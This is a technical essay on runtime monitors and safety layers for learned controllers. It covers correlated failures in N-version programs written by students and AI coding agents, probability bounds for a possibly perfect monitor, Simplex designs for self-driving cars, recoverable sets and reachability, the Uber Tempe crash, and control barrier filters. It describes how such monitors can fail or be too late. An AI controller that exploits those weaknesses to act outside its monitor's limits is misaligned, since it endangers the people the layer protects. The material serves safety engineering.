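N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, is meant to guard against shared mistakes by having several teams write the same program and letting the programs vote. Its supporters expected that teams who never spoke to each other would rarely make the same errors, so a majority vote would hide nearly every error.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities worked separately from one specification to write 27 versions of a program that reads radar points and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 test cases. The sets differed so that testing would not remove faults the versions had in common. Knight and Leveson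 then ran all 27 versions on the same million inputs.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

Algirdas Avizienis, who had championed the method at UCLA, and some of his former students blamed the result on casual programming and weak testing. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own published experiments. A NASA study with 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that independence did not hold for their programs,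 so predictions based on it might be far too optimistic. They had not concluded that voting was useless. In their data, three programs voting had an average failure rate of 0.00004, about 17 times lower than the 0.0007 for a single program. If failures had been independent, the rate would have been roughly 3 × 0.0007², or 0.0000015, which is 27 times lower still.

The programs did not even need to contain the same bug to fail together. Knight and Leveson found coincident failures from faults in unrelated parts of the code, because certain inputs were hard to handle whichever way the programmer approached them. A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, each program fails on a tenth of the hard demands, and neither ever fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on one demand in 1,000. Multiplication predicts that both will fail on one in a million,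 but the true figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. In general,

P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + Cov(*θ*₁, *θ*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two average failure rates and *θ* is the probability of failure on a particular demand. The covariance is positive whenever the two programs tend to find the same demands difficult.

Measuring a small covariance between the layers' failures requires observing joint failures, which are as rare as failures of the complete system. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) concludes that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the reliabilities aircraft need, and that independence isn't obvious enough to assume without justification.

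The question has returned now that AI can write new versions of a program cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents in 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance test. Of a million inputs, 429 made two or more of them fail, compared with an expected 115. Changing the language or the agent often didn't change which inputs a program failed on. Many programs made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They used the circle that passes through all three points, but a long, flat triangle fits inside a much smaller circle.

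Ron and colleagues still recommend voting, because groups of three failed on an average of 131 inputs, compared with 387 for single programs. That gain is less impressive than it looks, because one very bad program accounted for 56 per cent of all the single-program failures, and any two sound programs could outvote it. The 95th percentile fell only from 429 failures to 419. They also report that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed, but 10,296 of these contained at least two of the 27 programs, out of 48, that never failed individually, so their majority was always correct. Voting removed errors peculiar to one program but did little to remove errors that many programs shared.

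Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found much the same on 224 programming problems with 12 models. Groups of three or five programs achieved about 44 per cent of the improvement that independence would have given, and less than 30 per cent when one model had written them all. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming language or prompt. A controller and monitor written by the same model are therefore likely to share mistakes, even if their code looks very different.

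### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a legitimate way to multiply two probabilities when assessing a pair of protection systems. In the early 1990s, Littlewood had worked on the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which has two protection systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one ran about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults, and its required probability of failure on demand was 0.001. The other was hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

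Channel A is the complex system and channel B is the simple one. Channel B is "perfect" if it will never fail to act on a real demand, however long it operates. A channel that meets its specification may still not be perfect, because the specification may be wrong. Let *p*_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *p*_B the probability that B is not perfect. The analysis excludes hardware breakdowns because engineers understand them better and can add them separately.

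The plant is in danger only if both channels fail on the same demand. If B is perfect, that can't happen. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, namely that it fails every time A does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

= *p*_A × *p*_B

The last step depends on independence. If B failed on a particular demand, that would suggest the demand was hard, which makes A more likely to fail on it too. Knowing only that B is imperfect doesn't suggest that any particular demand is hard, because imperfection applies to B's whole design and is the same for every demand. The covariance that spoiled the calculation for two fallible programs therefore doesn't arise here.

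If A fails on one demand in 10,000 and B has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

or one failure in ten million demands. Had the 10⁻³ been B's probability of failure on demand, the multiplication would have been unjustified, and all anyone could say for certain is that both fail no more often than A does, on one demand in 10,000.

The result also covers aircraft-style monitoring, where a complex channel runs the machine and a simple channel monitors the complex one. The accident rate is then at most the rate of unsafe actions by the complex channel times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus the failure rate of whatever the two channels share. However, Littlewood and Rushby's monitor only raises an alarm, and something else has to deal with the loss of the main channel. In a Simplex design the backup policy does this, so the claim of perfection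 has to cover that policy as well as the monitor.

### Where the two numbers come from

Testing can provide channel A's probability of failure on demand. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 demands without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that this probability is at most 10⁻⁴, which Littlewood and Rushby regard as about the practical limit. The test demands have to occur in the same proportions as in real use, which is hard to ensure for a driving policy that will meet new towns and new weather.

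The probability that channel B is imperfect can't be measured as a frequency by operating it, because B is either perfect or not. Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that the same engineers might have produced by the same methods, and asking what fraction would be imperfect. In practice an assessor has to use the simplicity of the design, the proofs and the tests to judge how likely it is that a fault remains. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible but admit that nobody has experience of assigning them. Track records would take a long time to help, because by the rule Littlewood and Strigini used for development methods, an assessor with no other evidence would need about 1,000 perfect monitors in a row to justify 10⁻³. If testing finds even one fault in B, the claim no longer holds and the engineers have to replace the channel.

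In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose chance of failure is tiny but not necessarily zero.

Uncertainty about the two numbers can reintroduce dependence. An assessor who sees A fail in testing may doubt that the developers understood the requirements, and so trust B less too. Suppose the assessor thinks the developers were equally likely to have been careful, with *p*_A = 10⁻⁵ and *p*_B = 10⁻⁴, or careless, with *p*_A = 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ and *p*_B = 1.9 × 10⁻³. The averages are still 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but the average of the products is 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, nearly double the earlier answer.

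Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability *C* that something common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, makes both fail. The bound becomes approximately

*C* + *p*_A × *p*_B

British nuclear guidance recommends claiming no less than 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. With that value for *C*, the assessed risk in the example is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁷, and 99 per cent of it comes from *C*. Making the monitor a hundred times less likely to be imperfect would hardly change the total. Littlewood and Rushby think a real *C* of 10⁻⁷ could be plausible for a system with almost nothing shared, but they recommend 10⁻⁵ because *C* also has to account for dependence in the assessor's own beliefs.

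Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo avoid *C* by stating confidence about *p*_A and *p*_B separately. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that *p*_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that *p*_B is below 10⁻⁴, the doubts of 5 and 10 per cent add up to 15 per cent. The assessor can then be at least 85 per cent confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million, whatever the dependence between the two beliefs. However, 15 per cent is a lot of doubt for a safety case.

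### The second channel adds false trips

If either of two independent channels can shut the plant down, the probability that both miss a real emergency is the product of their individual miss probabilities, but the probability of a false trip is roughly the sum of their individual false-trip probabilities. When a monitor watches a working controller, every false trip comes from the monitor, and no other channel can cancel it.

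False trips also have far more opportunities to occur than real ones. Suppose real demands come once in 10,000 hours and the monitor makes ten checks a second. It then makes 360 million checks between real demands. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false trip, operators will see about 360 false trips for every real one.

Littlewood and Rushby therefore assign a separate probability to the monitor being imperfect at avoiding false trips. The false-trip rate is at most that probability multiplied by the rate at which an imperfect monitor would trip falsely, plus the rate of false trips from shared equipment such as sensors. They judge that a one-in-1,000 chance of imperfection is low enough for missed emergencies, because the main controller rarely fails. If false trips are dangerous, the chance of imperfection for false trips may have to be one in a million, unless testing shows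 that even an imperfect monitor would seldom trip falsely.

A monitor can be dangerous even when it works as specified. In May 1997, an Airbus A300 flying as American Airlines Flight 903 went through a succession of stalls and rolled violently. A monitor classed any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, so it registered a failed data connection and reset it. The pilots' main instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor met its specification and would have passed the usual verification, but the specification wrongly took a high roll rate as proof of bad data. Littlewood and Rushby advise having monitors check conditions taken from the aircraft's safety argument rather than from the software requirements. In the A340 incident, a check on how fuel was distributed between the tanks would have raised the alarm much earlier, and probably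 with few false alarms.

### Perception

A possibly perfect monitor has to be simple, which limits what it can detect. A pressure switch can detect a dangerous pressure as well as any neural network can, but no comparably simple device can recognize a cyclist. The engineer therefore has to choose between a monitor that recognizes little of the scene and one that needs its own neural network.

Perception Simplex, a design for self-driving cars that Sha helped develop, accepts the limited view. Its safety layer ignores what objects are and asks only whether something solid is in the way. It groups the points measured by a lidar, a laser scanner, with an ordinary geometrical algorithm, and its designers worked out when that algorithm is certain to find an obstacle. An obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* is always found if

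*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the settings. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.1 metres. The guarantee then covers a half-metre obstacle at up to 40 metres but a 20-centimetre one only within 10. With brakes that slow the car at 8 m/s² and no delay, the car could stop for the taller obstacle from about 90 km/h and for the shorter one from only 45 km/h. The formula therefore gives a maximum safe speed for the smallest obstacle that matters.

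If the network misses an obstacle that the lidar algorithm finds, the safety layer stops the car. But the algorithm can't determine which lane the obstacle is in, so the car also stops for objects beside its path. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proposes to reduce these unnecessary stops by sharing information between the network and the safety layer. The safety layer uses the network's estimate of the lane boundaries to brake for an obstacle in the car's own lane, release the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignore anything further away. It can also send the obstacle's position to the network's planner, which gives the planner a chance to steer around the obstacle before the safety layer forces a stop. The safety layer checks the new plan, so this second link adds little risk.

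Bansal and colleagues note that the first link violates safety standards for cars and aircraft, which prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable output from a learned component. They argue for an exception when that output and the function being checked do not depend on each other, as with lane detection and obstacle detection. The image processing that feeds the obstacle detector does not qualify, because one error there could make both the detector and the safety layer miss an obstacle. The proof shows that if the detected lanes are correct, a missed obstacle still can't cause a collision. Bansal and colleagues compare this condition to assuming that the brakes work, and point out that a car that can't find its lane is in danger anyway.

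In a driving simulator, the team replayed commands recorded on an empty road, so that the car behaved as if its network had missed the obstacle. With an obstacle in the car's lane, the unprotected car crashed in all ten runs, and both safety designs stopped it every time. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, Perception Simplex finished one of ten runs and the cooperative version finished seven, without a collision. In a different simulator, the link to the planner let the car complete 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle ahead. The team has not yet tested both links in one system.

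The gain in usefulness is large, but ten runs without a collision are evidence only that the collision rate is below about 26 per cent, so the case for safety depends on the proof. The proof assumes working sensors, stationary obstacles and correct lanes, so it does not cover the lane errors that cooperation makes dangerous. If the network misses a stopped lorry and also misplaces the lane boundary, Perception Simplex still brakes, but the cooperative layer may treat the lorry as being in the next lane and only release the throttle.

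Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this case and prove that the cooperative design is never worse than the unprotected network. They call the added risk marginal, but under their formula it can be large. Suppose a lane error directly causes an accident 10 per cent of the time and misleads the safety layer half the time, while an uncorrected missed obstacle causes an accident 90 per cent of the time. When both faults occur, the chance of an accident is 10 per cent with Perception Simplex, 51 per cent with the cooperative version and 91 per cent with no safety layer.

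How often both faults occur together is therefore crucial, and the rate may be high in the test system because one network produces both the lane boundaries and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar data. Neither output feeds into the other, but their errors can still be correlated, as were those of Knight and Leveson's students, who worked separately. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, identifies shared representations and shared data as a source of common failures.

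Suppose the network misses one obstacle in 10,000 and misplaces the lane one time in 1,000. If the errors are independent, they coincide once in ten million encounters. If a tenth of the missed obstacles are due to low sun that also hides the lane markings, both errors occur together about once in 100,000 encounters. Engineers could measure the overlap by checking both outputs against the same labelled driving scenes, including plenty with glare, rain and worn paint.

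## How does the monitor know when to take over?

A monitor has to take over while the backup policy can still succeed, and by the time the plant is close to disaster it is usually too late. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 4 metres per second. Its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 8 metres to stop. If the monitor takes over only when the wall is 1 metre away, the car hits it at about 3.7 metres per second.

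### Three sets of states

Engineers usually write the constraint set as an inequality, *φ*(*x*) ≥ 0, where *x* is the state and *φ* measures how far the plant is from breaking the constraint. For the car, *φ* is the distance to the wall. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, two aircraft must stay at least 30 metres apart, so *φ* is the distance between them minus 30 metres.

The recoverable set leaves out the states from which the backup policy could not keep the plant inside the constraint set for ever. The viability kernel is the largest set that any controller could keep safe with the plant's actual brakes, engines or valves. Outside the kernel, disaster is certain whatever the safety layer does. The sets are nested:

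recoverable set ⊆ viability kernel ⊆ constraint set

With distance *d*, speed *v* towards the wall and braking rate *a*, the car is in the viability kernel if *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*). The fastest safe speed at distance *d* is therefore √(2*ad*), which is 4 m/s at 8 metres if *a* is 1 m/s². A backup that brakes as hard as possible can save the car from every state in the kernel, so here the recoverable set and the kernel are the same. A backup that brakes half as hard, for passenger comfort, can stop within 8 metres only from 2.8 m/s or less. At 3.5 m/s, full braking would still prevent a collision, but this backup would not. If the car can also steer, the kernel includes states where it is too close to stop but can still swerve, and a backup that only brakes can't recover from those.

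These limits also assume that the brakes respond at once. Suppose the car is 8 metres away at 4 m/s, and the monitor acts half a second late while the learned policy accelerates at 1 m/s². In that half-second the car covers 2.125 metres and reaches 4.5 m/s, from which it needs another 10.125 metres to stop. The total is 12.25 metres, and the car hits the wall at 2.9 m/s. With a delay of *τ* and an acceleration of *c* during the delay, the car is recoverable only if

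*d* ≥ *vτ* + *cτ*²/2 + (*v* + *cτ*)²/2*a*

A half-second delay lowers the fastest safe speed at 8 metres from 4 m/s to about 3.1 m/s. The delay has to cover sensor lag, computing time, brake response and the interval between checks. For *c*, the engineer should use the strongest acceleration the engine can produce, because the policy isn't guaranteed to use less.

### Computing the region in advance

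For most plants, the recoverable set has no simple formula like the car's. Engineers can either compute an approximate set before the plant runs or simulate the backup during operation.

A common way to find a region of recoverable states in advance is to look for a Lyapunov function, a number calculated from the state that never rises while a particular controller is running, much as the energy of a pendulum with friction never rises. If the function starts below some level, it stays there. So if every state below that level satisfies the constraint, all of those states are recoverable.

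Hobbs and colleagues work through an object that its controller treats like a weight on a damped spring. Its position *x*₁ and speed *x*₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. Their function is

*V* = 1.2*x*₁² + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 1.1*x*₂²

With this controller as the backup, *V* changes at the rate −0.2*x*₁² − 2*x*₂², which is never positive. The states with *V* ≤ 1 form an ellipse inside the permitted square, so the monitor can leave the main controller in charge until *V* gets close to 1. The test takes a few multiplications, but it is conservative because it excludes some recoverable states. The ellipse covers only about 69 per cent of the square. For example, an object at position 0.9 moving inwards at speed 0.9 would stay within its limits under the backup, but *V* is 1.7 there, so the monitor would already have taken over.

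Finding the function is the hard part. Software can search for one automatically if the plant's equations are polynomials, but this takes a moderate to large amount of computation. For complicated plants, the region it finds may be much smaller than the true one.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability aims for the viability kernel itself. The engineer covers the state space with a grid and calculates, for each grid point, the smallest margin the plant would ever have if the controller did everything right from there. Call this value *W*. The calculation starts with *W* equal to the present margin *φ* and repeats the update

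*W*(*x*) ← the smaller of *φ*(*x*) and the best *W*(next state) that any action can reach

until the values settle. The points where *W* is zero or more form the kernel, and the best action at each point tells the backup what to do. For the car moving towards the wall, *W* works out as *d* − *v*²/2*a*. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, point out that the method can also treat the problem as a game in which the controller must keep the plant safe against disturbances. The update then assumes the worst disturbance for each action, so the resulting region allows for any gust or skid within the assumed limits.

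This method wastes little of the safe region, apart from what it loses to grid errors and pessimism about disturbances. Its weakness is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, as do the cell counts in Kresse and colleagues' proofs. At 100 points per variable and four bytes per value, the grid for an aircraft with six variables would take up 4 terabytes. If an obstacle appears that the calculation did not include, the engineer has to recompute the values.

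### Simulating the backup

The monitor can test one state at a time instead of mapping the whole region. It predicts the state that the proposed action would produce and simulates the backup policy from there for *T* seconds. It passes the action only if the simulated plant satisfies the constraint throughout and ends in a backup set, a small region where the backup policy is already known to keep the plant safe forever. For a car, the backup set could be all states in which it is stopped and clear of the wall. Without the endpoint condition, the simulation would show only that the plant satisfies the constraint for the first *T* seconds.

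Simulation works well with large state spaces, moving obstacles and changes to the plant, because the engineer only has to update the numbers in the model. However, the monitor has to finish a simulation at every control step during operation. The horizon also makes the test conservative. If the brakes deliver 1 m/s², a car travelling at 4 m/s needs 4 seconds to stop, so a 3-second simulation ends while the car is still moving. The monitor would not let the policy drive that fast even with the wall a kilometre away.

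A longer horizon solves this but takes more computing, and predictions get less accurate further ahead. The alternative is to enlarge the backup set with a region computed in advance. If the enlarged set includes every recoverable state at up to 2 m/s, the same 3-second horizon is enough for speeds up to 5 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues place the two methods at opposite ends of a scale, with more reliance on simulation as the plant gets more complex.

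Simulations also check the system only at separate moments. A car travelling at 20 m/s moves 2 metres in a tenth of a second, so a simulation with 0.1-second steps could move it through a lamp post without registering a collision. Shorter steps or a margin around each obstacle can prevent this.

### Simulating the wrong controller

A popular but unsafe shortcut is to simulate the learned policy and switch to the backup only if the policy appears to be heading for disaster. This avoids interventions when the policy was about to brake anyway, but *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-state plant on which it fails. The learned policy moves the plant from a safe state to one that is harmless in itself but from which both the learned policy and the backup lead to disaster. A monitor that looks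 one step ahead allows the move, and by the next step the backup can no longer prevent the disaster. Looking further ahead does not solve the problem in general, because another plant can have a longer path from the point of no return to the disaster.

The same thing happens to the car if it starts 8 metres from the wall at 4 m/s, the policy is accelerating at 1 m/s², and the monitor simulates one second of the policy's driving. The simulation shows no collision until about two-thirds of a second later, when the car is 5.2 metres from the wall and needs 10.8 metres to stop. If the car were driving towards a fixed wall at a constant speed, a lookahead as long as the stopping time would be enough, which may be why the shortcut does well in many tests.

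Switching at the edge of the recoverable set is safe as long as the plant starts inside it, because every action the monitor allows leads to another state in the set, and the backup keeps the plant there whenever it takes over. However, this rule can also block a safe policy. In Miller and colleagues' other counterexample, the learned policy moves harmlessly back and forth between two states, but the backup would fail in one of them, so the monitor never lets the policy run. Something similar could happen to a driving policy that is good at steering round obstacles if its backup can only brake.

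Miller and colleagues count this as a lost opportunity, since the policy was safe all along. But the move is safe only if the policy comes back as expected, and the recoverable-set rule has to be this cautious to avoid relying on that.

To recover some of the lost performance, Miller and colleagues train the switch itself by reinforcement learning. It earns reward for using the untrusted controller and pays a penalty for reaching an unsafe state. They prove that the best switching rule will be safe, if a safe rule exists, when the penalty is

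*r*ₘₐₓ / (*γ*ⁿ(1 − *γ*))

where *r*ₘₐₓ is the largest reward for a step, *γ* is the discount and *n* is the number of states. With their discount of 0.995, a plant with a million states would need a penalty more than 2,000 digits long. They replaced *n* with the length of a training episode, at most 400 steps, which brings the penalty down to about 1,500. The proof then covers only violations within an episode, and only if training finds the best rule.

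In a simulation of one aircraft following another past obstacles, the learned switch let the untrusted controller fly 89 per cent of the time and took about 4 milliseconds per decision. A switch that computed all the states the untrusted controller could reach let it fly 65 per cent of the time and took 193 milliseconds. But when one vehicle followed another past a rectangular obstacle, the learned switch left the untrusted controller in charge only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the other switch. Neither switch had a safety violation in 100 random runs of each scenario, which by the 3/*n* rule supports a failure rate below about 3 per cent.

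In a separate set of tests, the lookahead methods had three violations, all in adaptive cruise control, and the learned switch had none. Miller and colleagues link these violations to the flaw in the shortcut. But they also report using the recoverable set for cruise control, which should have ruled out violations according to their proof. The tests varied the car's starting position and speed, so the car may have started outside the set.

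A learned switch also relies on how a particular controller behaves, so replacing that controller means training and checking the switch again. Avoiding that work is one of the main attractions of a safety layer. The switch is itself a neural network, so it raises the same verification problem as the policy it supervises.

### Racing cars at one-tenth scale

Musau and colleagues tested real-time reachability on one-tenth-scale model racing cars. Twenty times a second, the monitor computed a chain of boxes containing every position the car could reach in the next second if the proposed steering and speed stayed constant. It did the same for the other cars, assuming that each kept its current velocity. If the car's boxes touched a wall, an obstacle or another car's boxes, the backup took over.

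The monitor had 25 milliseconds for each check. It started with coarse time steps and kept halving them as time allowed, because finer steps give tighter boxes and so fewer false trips.

This method looks ahead at the main controller's action, and Miller and colleagues cite an earlier version of it as not safe in general. Musau and colleagues chose the one-second horizon partly by measuring how long the car took to stop from speeds below 1.5 m/s. This partly answers the objection for fixed walls, but not for other cars, which can swerve.

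The team tried three main controllers in simulation: one that followed a fixed path, one that steered towards the widest gap, and a neural network trained to imitate the path follower from camera images. Each drove 60 one-minute runs without the safety layer and 60 with it, at speeds from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s.

| Main controller | Runs with a collision, no safety layer | Runs with a collision, with safety layer |
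|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |

The layer eliminated the path follower's collisions and cut the network's by about 70 per cent, but it made the gap follower worse. With the layer on, the gap follower crashed ten times, always at 0.5 m/s with the smaller number of opponents, a setting in which it had never crashed without the layer. The backup may have got in the way of the other cars, because it drove at no more than 0.3 m/s and they drove at 0.5 m/s.

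The backup was a slower version of the gap follower, and the team had not verified it, so even a correct decision to switch could end in a crash. A much longer horizon eliminated the remaining collisions, but the backup then drove far more of the time.

On the real car's computer, the checks took about 10 milliseconds on average. At 1 m/s, 0.03 per cent of them overran the 25-millisecond limit, or roughly one late check every three minutes. On the computer that ran the simulations, nearly 3 per cent did. Both computers ran ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee that a task finishes on time. The narrow track also improved the real car's figures, because the monitor kept finding unsafe actions there, and each one it found cut a calculation short.

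### Margins for error

A monitor works from measurements and a model, and both contain errors. Suppose the car's distance reading may be wrong by 0.5 metres and its speed reading by 0.2 m/s, and the brakes may deliver only 0.8 m/s² instead of 1. If the monitor assumes the worst of each and allows for the half-second delay, the fastest speed it can permit at 8 metres is about 2.4 m/s, compared with 4 m/s with perfect information and instant brakes. The brakes and sensors will usually do better than the worst case, so the car will usually drive more slowly than it needs to.

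Reachability analysis makes the same allowance by starting from a range of possible states and letting the model's constants vary within limits, which makes the boxes larger. Musau and colleagues measured how this affected the share of time the neural network was allowed to drive. The table shows the results when the monitor knew the car's exact position and when the car had to estimate it from its sensors.

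| Uncertainty in the model's constants | Network in control, exact position | Network in control, estimated position |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 77% |
| 10% | 80% | 73% |
| 20% | 63% | 58% |
| 30% | 45% | 42% |
| 45% | 38% | 2% |

Uncertainty of up to 10 per cent had little effect. At 45 per cent, with an estimated position, the boxes grew to about 240 times their original area, and nearly every action appeared to risk a collision. A team that measures its plant more accurately can therefore give the learned policy more freedom without accepting more risk.

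With a margin, the backup should also be able to bring the plant back if a gust pushes it past the switching boundary. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend switching some way inside the recoverable set and choosing a backup that pulls the plant inwards from the strip between the switching boundary and the edge of the set.

### Giving control back

After an intervention, an unlatched monitor returns control to the learned controller as soon as its safety test passes again. A latched monitor keeps the backup active until the plant meets a separate release condition.

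Unlatched switching tends to chatter. Suppose the car brakes slightly better than the monitor predicts. A moment of braking then leaves extra room, so the monitor returns control, the policy accelerates, and the monitor brakes again. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment and make the ride unpleasant for passengers. Filters that gradually adjust an action avoid most of the problem.

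Control can return to the main controller after a fixed time, when the system reaches a particular state, or when a human operator decides. Musau and colleagues returned control only after the main controller had proposed safe actions for 30 control periods, or 1.5 seconds.

Another option is to use two thresholds, but in the car and wall example the monitor may then never return control. It could take over when the spare distance, *d* − *v*²/2*a*, falls below half a metre, and return control when it rises above 2 metres. If the brakes perform exactly as assumed, the spare distance stays the same throughout the stop, because every metre the car travels shortens its stopping distance by a metre. The car stops half a metre from the wall, so the spare distance never reaches 2 metres. The rule needs an exception, such as allowing the policy to reverse.

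Latching has a cost too. If the intervention was a false trip, the plant is stuck with the backup for longer.

### False trips and the Tempe crash

Larger margins and longer horizons make the monitor intervene earlier, so they usually increase the number of false trips. The acceptable number depends on the plant. If lift doors reopen for no reason, people lose a few seconds, so designers can accept many false trips to avoid closing the doors on someone. But one fighter pilot told researchers that a single false recovery by the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system would probably make pilots switch it off.

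Uber's engineers worried about false alarms when they designed the emergency braking for the company's self-driving test cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

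The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and there was no way to set which system's command the brakes should follow if the two conflicted. Uber's system could brake in an emergency, but it first waited one second, a feature called "action suppression". The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator time to take over. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres.

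The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres from her and travelling at 44 mph. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then suppressed braking for a second without alerting the operator. By then, it could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. In that case, it was designed to sound an alarm and slow down gradually rather than brake fully to reduce the force of the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

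Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which it could build up to 5 m/s² per second, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. From 20 m/s, or about 45 mph, the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop, and it was that far from the pedestrian about 2.3 seconds before impact. A second of suppression adds another 20 metres, which moves the last chance to stop back to about 3.3 seconds before impact, when the system was still alternating between classifying the pedestrian as "vehicle" and "other".

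When the system recognized the emergency, the car was only about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Even immediate braking, within Uber's limits, would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. The late recognition and the slow build-up of braking therefore probably mattered more in this crash than the suppression.

A car can miss someone walking across its path just by slowing down. Volvo simulated its system with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, and in 17 of the 20 cases the car slowed enough for her to get clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked ideally, so the real system might have done less well. Even so, the NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing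 them.

Uber relied on the operator instead. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked back at the road about a second before impact. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor operator supervision among the contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one a few months before the crash.

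After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, let braking force build up four times as fast, and allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. It also moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's systems could stay on, and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. At full braking of 7 m/s², a car needs about 9 metres to stop from that speed, compared with 29 metres from 45 mph, so the system did not have to predict a pedestrian's path nearly as far ahead.

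## Can the layer correct single actions, and should the policy train with it?

The monitors described so far either leave the learned policy in control or switch to the backup. A safety filter can also use much the same calculations to adjust a single action while the policy stays in control. Whether the policy should train with the filter is less settled. A policy trained with its filter usually performs better with it than one whose filter is added only at deployment, but it may also learn to rely on the filter unless training discourages this.

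### The closest permitted action

Many filters that correct actions use a control barrier function, a certificate function *h* that is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. The filter permits an action only if

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*κh*

where *κ* is a positive constant. With *κ* at 1 per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by at most 10 metres per second, and a margin of 1 metre by at most 1 metre per second. At zero it may not shrink at all, so a plant that starts inside the region stays there.

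If the proposed action *u*ₚ breaks this condition, the filter looks for the closest action that meets it:

minimize ‖*u* − *u*ₚ‖² subject to the barrier condition and the actuators' limits

This is a quadratic program, which a computer can usually solve within one control step. It requires the action to enter the plant's equations linearly, as forces and torques usually do.

For the car approaching a wall, *h* can be the spare distance, *d* − *v*²/2*a*. If *u* is the car's acceleration, the spare distance changes at the rate −*v* − *vu*/*a*, and the condition becomes

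*u* ≤ *a*(*κh*/*v* − 1)

Suppose the car is 35 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s². It needs 25 metres to stop, so *h* is 10. With *κ* at 1, the highest permitted acceleration is 8 × (10/20 − 1), or −4 m/s². The policy proposes to speed up at 1 m/s², so the filter brakes at 4 m/s² instead. If the policy had proposed braking at 5 m/s², the filter would have left the action unchanged. A tenth of a second later, the car is 33 metres from the wall at 19.6 m/s, *h* is 9, and the limit has tightened to −4.3 m/s².

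A switching monitor would do nothing until the spare distance ran out, then brake at the full 8 m/s². The filter brakes earlier and more gently. A larger *κ* delays the intervention. If *κ* were 2, the car in the example could still coast.

The program only has to pick the smaller of two numbers when there is a single action, but with several actions it also has to pick a direction. Suppose a robot's accelerations to the east and north may add up to at most 2 m/s², and the policy proposes 3 east and 1 north. The closest permitted pair is 2 east and 0 north.

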